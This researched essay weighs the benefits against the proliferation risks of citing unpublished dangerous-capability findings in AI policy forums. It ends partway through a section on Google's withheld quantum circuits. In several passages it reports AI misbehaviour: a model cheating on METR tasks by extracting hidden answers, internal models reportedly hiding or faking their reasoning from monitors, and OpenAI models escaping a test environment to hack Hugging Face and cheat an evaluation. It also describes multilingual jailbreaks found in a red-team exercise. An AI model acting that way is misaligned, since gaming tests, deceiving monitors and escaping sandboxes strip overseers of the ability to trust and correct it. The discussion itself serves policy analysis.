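# Citing unpublished findings about dangerous AI capabilities in policy discussions: better decisions against the risk of spread

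## What is the choice, and who faces it?

Much of AI policy is worked out in governance forums, meaning any setting where people discuss what rules or actions AI calls for, such as parliamentary hearings, closed expert meetings, negotiations between governments and threads on public websites. Some participants know of non-public findings, which are unpublished results of experiments or evaluations, known only to the people who produced them and anyone they have told. These participants have to decide whether to cite what they know. The choice is difficult when a finding concerns a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused the system or lost control of it, such as finding attacks on software or helping to make a pathogen. Citing the finding may lead to a better rule, but it may also hasten proliferation, the spread of the capability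 to people or states that did not have it.

In an invented case, a researcher at an organisation that tests AI models for their developers attends a closed meeting on a draft rule. The rule would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities to the government before releasing it, but would exempt models that a company uses only internally. The official who drafted the rule defends the exemption by saying that internal models are probably no more capable than public ones. Three weeks earlier, however, the researcher's team tested an internal model that broke into a simulated company network in nine out of ten runs. The best public model had failed every time. The developer has not published the result, and she does not know whether it will. The official asks her what she thinks of the exemption.

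She can keep the finding to herself or share some of it. How much she shares is the level of detail, which has five steps. Each step normally includes the ones before it.

| Level of detail | What the speaker tells | What the researcher could say or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That a relevant finding exists | An unpublished result bears on this exemption |
| 2. Domain | The field it belongs to | It concerns attacks on computer networks |
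| 3. Size of the effect | How well the model did, and against what comparison | The internal model succeeded nine times in ten; the best public model never did |
| 4. Method | How the testers got the result and how the model achieved it | The tools her team gave the model, and the kind of weakness it exploited |
| 5. Working materials | Whatever would let someone repeat it | Prompts, transcripts, attack code |

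At the first level, the official learns that his assumption may be wrong, but he has to take her word for it and can't tell how far off it might be. At the third level, he gets an answer to his question. The fourth would let a specialist on his staff judge whether the test was fair, and the fifth would let that specialist rerun it, which is more than anyone needs to redraft a clause.

Whether to name a model's developer is a separate decision. When the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) released its first test results in 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. Readers got results in domains such as cyber attack and biology without learning which company had built each model.

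Keeping silent about a finding is harder than it looks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, warns its staff in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that even confirming that they do *not* have access to something gives information away by exclusion. Someone who answers "no, nothing like that" at four meetings and declines to answer at the fifth has revealed a good deal. METR therefore rehearses such questions with new employees in mock interviews. Its policy also asks staff to base comments about AI developers only on public information, and to avoid blanket statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". A METR employee in the researcher's position would have to argue about the exemption using only public information.

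### How tests produce findings

AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities in several ways. It uses automated benchmarks, which give a quick measure of a model's abilities from its answers to hundreds of questions, and red-teaming, in which specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model. It also runs human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials. In these, representative users, such as novices, attempt potentially harmful tasks, and testers measure whether the model improves their performance.

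A score from any of these means little without a comparison. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models troubleshoot difficult laboratory protocols. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Without knowing that, a reader would think a model that scored 40% had done poorly.

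Testers also need techniques for bringing out the most a model can do, known as elicitation, because a model on public sale will refuse many of the requests that matter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (they can question the model and read its answers), grey-box (they see some of its internal workings) and white-box (they see everything and can retrain it). Even with black-box access, a developer may switch off the filters around the model and supply a version that does not refuse. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a capability, but they may also learn things no ordinary user could discover, including ways around the safeguards, which would help an attacker if they leaked. This is one reason the fourth level of detail is much more sensitive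 than the third.

A test that AISI made public on 1 December 2026 is an example of the end product. With help from a security company, the institute had built a hardened imitation of a company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI listed many caveats, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*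 (2026) reports that AISI also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the models could probably do more than it had shared. Until that Tuesday these results were not public, and somebody who knew of them could have been in a meeting like the researcher's.

The conditions under which a finding was measured matter as much as the number, and people who cite a finding from memory tend to leave them out. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR regarded neither figure as robust. A committee that heard only one of them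 from a witness would have been badly informed, even if the witness quoted it accurately.

### Why many findings stay unpublished

The most obvious reason is misuse. AISI says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* said that the institute also kept its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, presumably because a developer who knew the test could prepare a model for it.

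Developers can have commercial as well as safety reasons for withholding findings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who says that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may also want to avoid embarrassment, since worrying behaviour can damage their reputation if it becomes public. A researcher may well not know why a developer is withholding her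 finding. Disclosure would mainly harm the developer if the aim is to protect its market position, but it would harm strangers if the developer is withholding the finding because an attacker could use it.

Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. Other arrangements have different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact information about themselves or withdraw from the exercise without a public announcement. Anthropic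 now has three tiers of outside evaluator, and only the lowest needs its approval to publish. Apollo Research is examining OpenAI's models from inside the company. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Such terms can limit how much detail of a finding is shared. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

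A finding can go unpublished for political reasons even when it is neither dangerous nor proprietary. In the autumn of 2024, the US standards agency NIST was involved in an exercise in which outside researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The report on the exercise was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several unnamed sources told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. One of the participants confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote the report and that it was not published, but the evidence for the political motive comes from the unnamed sources.

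The number of unpublished findings about dangerous AI capabilities is probably growing. Since August 2026 the White House has had a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to release the results or even say that a review took place. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

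The people who face the choice include company employees, outside evaluators, government testers, academics who joined a single exercise, and officials whom any of these have briefed. For example, the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings feed into its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Because a researcher is unlikely to be the only person who could speak, the unilateralist's curse applies. This is the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone.

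### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for the harm she might do comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An information hazard, writes Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information falls outside the definition. If the researcher exaggerated her result she might do damage, but of another kind. Four of Bostrom's types matter here:

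- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known, as when defenders talk so much about viral attacks that an enemy concludes viruses are worth a look.
- A signalling hazard comes from what listeners can infer about the speaker, as when a scholar takes up a topic that is popular with cranks and colleagues start to wonder.

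Of the five levels of detail, the fifth, working materials, carries the data hazard, but the first two can already carry the other three hazards, so revealing only that a capability exists is not necessarily harmless. If the researcher said that an internal model can break into networks, any competitor in the room would learn that it can be done and that somebody has done it. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. A digest of writing on the subject by Nonlinear, a charity incubator, includes the argument that the general idea may sometimes be most of the danger, because the insight is harder to come by than the steps that follow. How often that holds for AI is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between pathogens and phishing emails.

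The vocabulary is not by itself a reason for silence either. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but explicitly did not address how common those harms are or how they compare with the benefits. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Openly refusing to discuss a finding in a meeting can likewise draw attention to it.

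### Who hears it, and what record remains

Nonlinear's digest lists two options between silence and full disclosure: sharing only part of the information, or sharing it with only some people. The first is a matter of how much detail to give, and the second depends largely on where the information is shared. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has drafted reporting tiers that combine the two.

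Anyone can follow a public hearing, and its transcript permanently records what each witness said under her name. An online forum reaches just as far, but it has no chair to stop a line of questioning, and the author may be anonymous. She can delete her post but not the copies other people have made. Only people with a security clearance may attend a classified briefing, the record is kept secret, and the law punishes leaks. Speakers can therefore give the most detail there, but most of the academics, foreign delegates and campaigners who take part in AI policy are excluded, and those who do attend cannot use what they heard to explain their views in open debate.

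A closed meeting lies between these, and it is where people most often misjudge their protection. The guest list is short and there may be no transcript, but what guests may do afterwards depends on what they agreed at the start. Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which the London think tank Chatham House adopted in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*. Chatham House's official wording says "participants are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* describes it as a compromise between private meetings, where participants may not repeat what was said, and events on the record. Chatham House recommends going "off the record" when the Rule is not strict enough.

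The Rule protects the researcher but lets her finding spread. Suppose she answers the official at the third level. The Rule allows a lawyer for a rival developer to report that same afternoon that an internal model somewhere breaks into company networks nine times in ten, as long as he does not say who told him. Few organisations test internal models, so his client may guess where the finding came from. The official can use the figure in his written case for dropping the exemption, but he cannot say where he got it, so his colleagues will have to decide how much weight to give a figure with no named source.

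## What does policy lose when findings stay private?

The official who drafted the exemption was guessing when he said that internal models are probably no more capable than public ones. If nobody in the room corrects him, his guess goes into the rule. Paul Christiano has argued in detail that this kind of ignorance does serious harm. Christiano helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI testing centre. In 2023 the evaluation team that has since become METR asked him to write down his views on how much it should publish.

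Christiano was writing about language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and carry out a task in steps. He wanted testers to share their tasks, the results for particular agents, and accounts of what the agents did well or badly. He would even have accepted the release of small improvements in agent design where testers could not separate these from the results. That reaches the fourth level of detail and part of the fifth. The team's own account of testing GPT-4 and Claude that summer left out the transcripts and the workings of the agents, and Christiano thought it should eventually be considerably more open.

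### The case for sharing

Christiano argues that people make mistakes when they underestimate a model. Developers decide how heavily to guard a model by asking what a thief could do with it, so one that underrates its model will spend too little on security. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Reckless policies are also easier to defend while the facts are unclear. Christiano guesses that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent, though he says the effect is hard to quantify.

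He then argues that information about capabilities has more effect on governments than on investors. Short of a dramatic accident, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, he expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that would get governments to act. Investors would respond less, because plenty of people were already building AI as fast as they could. A shortage of chips, money and trained staff held them back, and a few more enthusiasts would not change that.

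People who work with language models every day have a good sense of what the models can do, even without published tests, but most legislators and officials don't. People outside the field therefore learn more from a published result than the people who are pushing AI forward hardest do.

Christiano accepted that sharing has a cost. Some people who learn that models are better than they thought will invest more, and a good description of a model's weaknesses may help researchers to fix them. But he argued that early investment uses up the easy improvements and so slows progress later. For work on agents, he guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would give back half a day later, and he had sympathy for estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9. He also guessed that a day later on, when AI is powerful and many more people are working on its risks, is worth about twice as much as a day now. On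 those figures the gain and the loss cancel out:

−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities in general are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called this a wild guess, and his argument gives no stronger basis for it. The estimate is useful because it shows which quantities a critic would have to dispute.

### What has changed since 2023

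Two of Christiano's premises were about agents, and both are now out of date. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they worked through steps that a person could read and judge. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI risk, replied at the time that developers would soon train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would leave much less for anyone to read. Habryka's prediction has held up better. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) names reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) as one technique behind recent gains. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

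The other premise was that companies were investing little in agents. Christiano feared that if they spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents would pile up and then arrive all at once, so he thought it was better to make them early. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so this reason for welcoming faster progress is much weaker.

The argument still holds without either premise, but it is weaker because it no longer offers reassurance that faster progress might do no harm. Christiano gave two independent reasons for sharing, and he based his ratio of 5 to 10 on the general value of understanding, not on the merits of agents. Habryka rejected the claim about agents but still thought that sharing information on capabilities was good overall.

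Other changes since 2023 also affect the ratio. Christiano expected capability information to matter most in the absence of a serious accident, and something close to one has now happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The next day Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, cited the disclosure as proof that the government's testing centre was urgently needed, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters pressing the two companies for explanations and calling for hearings. These reactions support Christiano's claim that such information influences politicians. They also suggest that one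 more test result now adds less than it would have in 2023, because so much is already public.

Policy loses more when the private findings concern an unreleased model. In 2023, an official could open an account and try GPT-4, but officials cannot try a model that a company keeps for its own use, so non-public findings are nearly the only evidence they have about it.

Christiano's ratio also leaves out misuse. He was mainly weighing the risk that AI systems take control from people, and the downside of openness he considered was faster progress. He did not count the help a finding might give to a criminal who breaks into networks or to someone trying to make a pathogen. The researcher therefore can't rely on the ratio alone to decide what to say about a model that breaks into company networks.

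### How badly experts judge without current results

Christiano gave no data for his premise that people without current information judge capabilities badly, but some exists for biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Participants estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

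Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, about twice the average of the human experts, and beat 94% of them on questions from their own specialties.

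An error of five years or more matters because these experts also thought governments could reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A government that expected the capability in the 2030s had little reason to hurry with a screening law, but the o3 result was a reason to start at once.

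The study does not show that secrecy caused the mistake, because the participants made their predictions before the result came in. It measures how quickly an expert's guess goes out of date, which is a related problem, but it did not test officials who were denied a known result. The risk figures are also judgements. Nobody has observed a fivefold rise in epidemics, and answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than solving them in a laboratory.

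Experts erred in the opposite direction when predicting the results of a later experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with very little instruction. Some had only the internet, while the rest also had mid-2025 AI models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

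Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates were much closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of that agreement. Today's models are far stronger than those in the trial, so its result is little guide to current risk. But it does show that keeping findings private can deprive policymakers of reassurance as well as warnings. A reassuring result can spare legitimate researchers an unnecessary restriction. If only people with alarming findings feel obliged to share them in a governance forum, the other participants will hear a biased sample, even if every speaker quotes the numbers correctly.

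### Gaps in the evidence that governments share

After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a yearly report that is the closest thing they have to a common account of the evidence. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed, because models improve faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects.

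For biological and chemical weapons, the main gap is between what a model can do in a test and how much it adds to the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that testers publish results in varying detail or withhold them as sensitive. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. Some studies never take place because a researcher who measured how much AI helps people build a weapon could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They also tend to test one tool at a time, although an attacker might combine several. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether these limits make the published evaluations too alarming or not alarming enough.

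The published evidence on cyberattacks also has faults. A model may score too high because its training data included the test questions, or too low because the testers elicited its abilities poorly. Outside testers have reportedly got more hacking skill out of some models than pre-release tests found. An outsider can't correct for either fault without knowing how the testers worked, which is fourth-level detail.

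Publishing more would close only some of these gaps. It would give governments the results that testers withhold, but not the studies that the law prevents anyone from running. Even so, withheld results matter more here than in other areas of AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many real incidents of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattack, but little real-world experience of catastrophic risks, for which the evidence comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. The police will learn about fraud from its victims whether or not an AI company publishes anything. For a capability that nobody has yet used to cause a catastrophe, a withheld test result may be much of the direct evidence. Experts who assess the risk without it may be as wrong as the participants in the forecasting study, most of whom did not expect AI to match the top virologists until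 after 2030.

The gap also grows as published reports age. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, so a delegate who relies on their report at a meeting today learns nothing from it about GPT-6 Astra or any other model of the past year.

### Secrecy that has little to do with danger

The fact that a finding is unpublished is a poor reason to assume it is too dangerous to publish, as the US government's recent record shows.

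The exercise whose report NIST never released took place over two days in the autumn of 2024 and involved about 40 researchers. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards of several AI systems, The Decoder reports. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would give out information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The participant who confirmed the report's existence in *unofficial publication* says that it documented the exploits the teams had used, so there was a case for holding part of it back. But the researchers had also tested NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Publishing that finding could have helped the agency to improve the framework without helping attackers. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for more such exercises and a revision of the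 framework.

The White House framework for testing new models keeps the rules of the test secret as well as the results. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News notes that outsiders cannot tell what standards the companies have to meet, or whether they are disclosing new breakthroughs. The public does know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model, because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so and called the process productive.

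That August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to limit access to advanced models. The senators wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked for a public framework and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security. Their request separates the criteria, which companies need to plan and voters need to judge the policy, from any details that would help an enemy.

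The most direct loss came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, which used to publish assessments of what models could do and how they compared. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop while they put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Security was one motive, but some officials also saw a contest over control of testing, with Cairncross and his allies seeking a larger say. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, since officials who want control of a subject have a reason to describe it as a matter of security.

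Politicians of both parties objected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, the Republican senator called for publication to resume for the sake of American competitiveness. In *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that the centre no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings seem unlikely to help an attacker. In November the centre still was not publishing, and its staff had begun to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics feared officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, although others thought closeness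 to the president might bring the centre more money.

### What lawmakers do with a leak

When official findings are no longer published, lawmakers have to rely more on what insiders tell reporters. The Axios report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

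Politicians responded within a day, and Mills (2026) collected the reactions in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a halt to advanced AI development. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly. All four are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

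One leak thus served to justify anything from inspections to a complete stop. That is to be expected when an account stays mostly at the first two levels of detail. The sources named the fields in which the models had advanced, including cybersecurity and AI research, but a legislator choosing between Kelly's proposal and Sanders's would need to know what the models did, in which tests, and how often. Anonymous sources are also self-selected, since employees who see no cause for alarm have less reason to call a reporter. The companies could answer only in general terms unless they published the results.

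*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on the most advanced models that were before Congress or in draft ten days after the leak. Bills of that scope take longer than ten days to write, so the leak can't have produced them. They differ on the question the researcher's official had to decide. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before a company deploys it, even internally, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The choice between them depends partly on how dangerous internal models are, and most of the evidence on that is not public.

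Better information would not guarantee a better law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes two other obstacles: legislation moves slowly, and the president resists anything that might hold back an industry he considers vital to global competition. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may have helped the bills more than any test result.

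### Money and soldiers

Christiano's argument assumes that evidence of a dangerous capability leads mainly to caution. Such evidence can also attract investors and generals, because a company's warning about its own product can advertise the product's power. Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in November 2026 it made the largest initial share offering in history. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed a new model for safety reasons, and asked for the government to have the power to halt development. The shares rose more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

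The share price is weak evidence of how investors respond to news of a dangerous capability, though, because it has moved both ways. On the morning of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading. The rise on 30 November followed a slide the week before and came amid speculation about mathematical breakthroughs at the leading companies.

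The evidence on military and security interest is better. Hindustan Times reports that the administration's hands-off approach to AI fell into disarray after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks, and that officials who wanted security to count for more in testing gained influence. President Trump has since put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Christiano was right that evidence of capability would move policy, but in this case it moved policy towards publishing less evidence.

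The best reply is that silence in a governance forum mostly keeps information from the people trying to write the rules. American security agencies can examine models before release under the June order, and the companies that raise the money know their own results, so neither depends on what a witness says at a hearing. Legislators, officials in smaller countries and independent researchers have no such access. Christiano's point about investment has also grown stronger as the sums have increased, because a company that has just completed the largest share offering in history will not build much faster after a committee hears one more test result.

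A specific finding is also more useful to an official than to an investor. Officials need to know that an internal model succeeded nine times in ten where the best public model always failed, but they don't need the developer's name. Without that name, investors would not know which shares to buy. A vague warning that some new model is frighteningly powerful gives officials much less information and excites investors just as much.

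The reply is weaker for people who have no early access and want the capability themselves. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal group may not know that a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, and might learn it from one sentence by the researcher.

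## How much does it help others to learn that something is possible?

That sentence would only remove doubt about whether the capability is possible, without giving any attack code or method. A small calculation shows why that can be enough to help others.

Suppose a team is wondering whether to look for the solution to a problem. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a solution exists, and a 30% chance of finding it if it does. Success would be worth 100, and trying costs 5. The expected gain, before the cost, is

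0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3

This is less than 5, so the team works on something else. Then it hears that somebody has a solution. It learns nothing about how the solution works, but the first number in the sum is now 1:

1 × 0.30 × 100 = 30

Now the team tries.

By the same arithmetic, when there is a one in ten chance that a solution exists, a team has reason to start only if it has a better than even chance of finding one that does exist. Once everyone knows that a solution exists, a chance of just over 5% is enough. The announcement therefore draws in teams whose chance is between 5% and 50%, since stronger teams were already looking and weaker ones still have no reason to. It also makes little difference to teams that expected the news. A team with a 30% chance of success would have tried without the announcement if it had put the chance that a solution exists above one in six.

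The calculation leaves out two things that make the effect larger. A team that knows a solution exists will keep going after failures that would otherwise have discouraged it. And an announcement usually reveals more than the solution's existence. If it includes how well the solution works, it may show where to look, which also raises the 30%.

### The circuits that Google withheld

The best natural experiment comes from quantum computing. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects bitcoin payments, web traffic and much else. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, but the people who must replace the cryptography need to know how large it would have to be.

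In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to reduce the resources needed for the attack about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time, as Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, people questioned whether publishing was wise, because some companies might not replace their cryptography in time. Google published a compromise at the end of March 2026.

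In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) gave the resources needed for two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design with a comparable number of gates used about 200 million and roughly twice as many qubits. They withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the machine. On the scale of five levels of detail, Google disclosed the first three and withheld nearly all of the fourth and fifth.

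Google offered a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. This is a cryptographic method of proving that one has a solution without revealing it. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, which has to perform point addition, the step that uses most of the attack's computing resources. The program runs the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers, counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if the circuit fails or exceeds the stated limits. It derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so that nobody can build a circuit to suit inputs chosen in advance. The proof shows that the program ran to the end on some circuit that Google has.

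Babbush and colleagues thought the figures had to be published, because people who overestimate how difficult an attack would be will delay defending against it. They wanted a proof because unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in a currency. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

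Some specialists doubted from the start that the smaller circuit would stay secret. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas, wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find it once they knew it existed. In a thread on a cryptographers' mailing list, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Simon, 2026), Marcel Tiepelt found the result unsurprising given earlier work on another cryptosystem. Jeffrey Burdges thought a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce it.

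About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a rival proof that passed Google's own checks. It claimed an absurd result, a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had exploited two mistakes in the checking program, not found a better circuit. The program didn't reject invalid operation codes, and one of these carried out a Toffoli gate without adding it to the count. The true count was about 6 million gates. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, which allowed the company to erase qubits in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Google patched the program, and a note on the revised version from Babbush and colleagues records the repair. Google's figures were sound, but for two weeks outsiders who relied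 on the proof were trusting software that could have certified a fake. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programmers and their tools.

Then, about two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits with almost the same costs. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, compares them with Google's for a single point addition:

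| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

A full attack takes 28 of these additions and some table look-ups. By Schrottenloher's formula, the version with the fewest gates needs about 58 million in all, against 64 million for Google's. The French circuits may not actually need fewer gates, though. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that Google published upper limits and never disclosed its actual figures.

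### Gidney's reasons, and a problem with the experiment

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and gave three reasons why he would not use a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose again.

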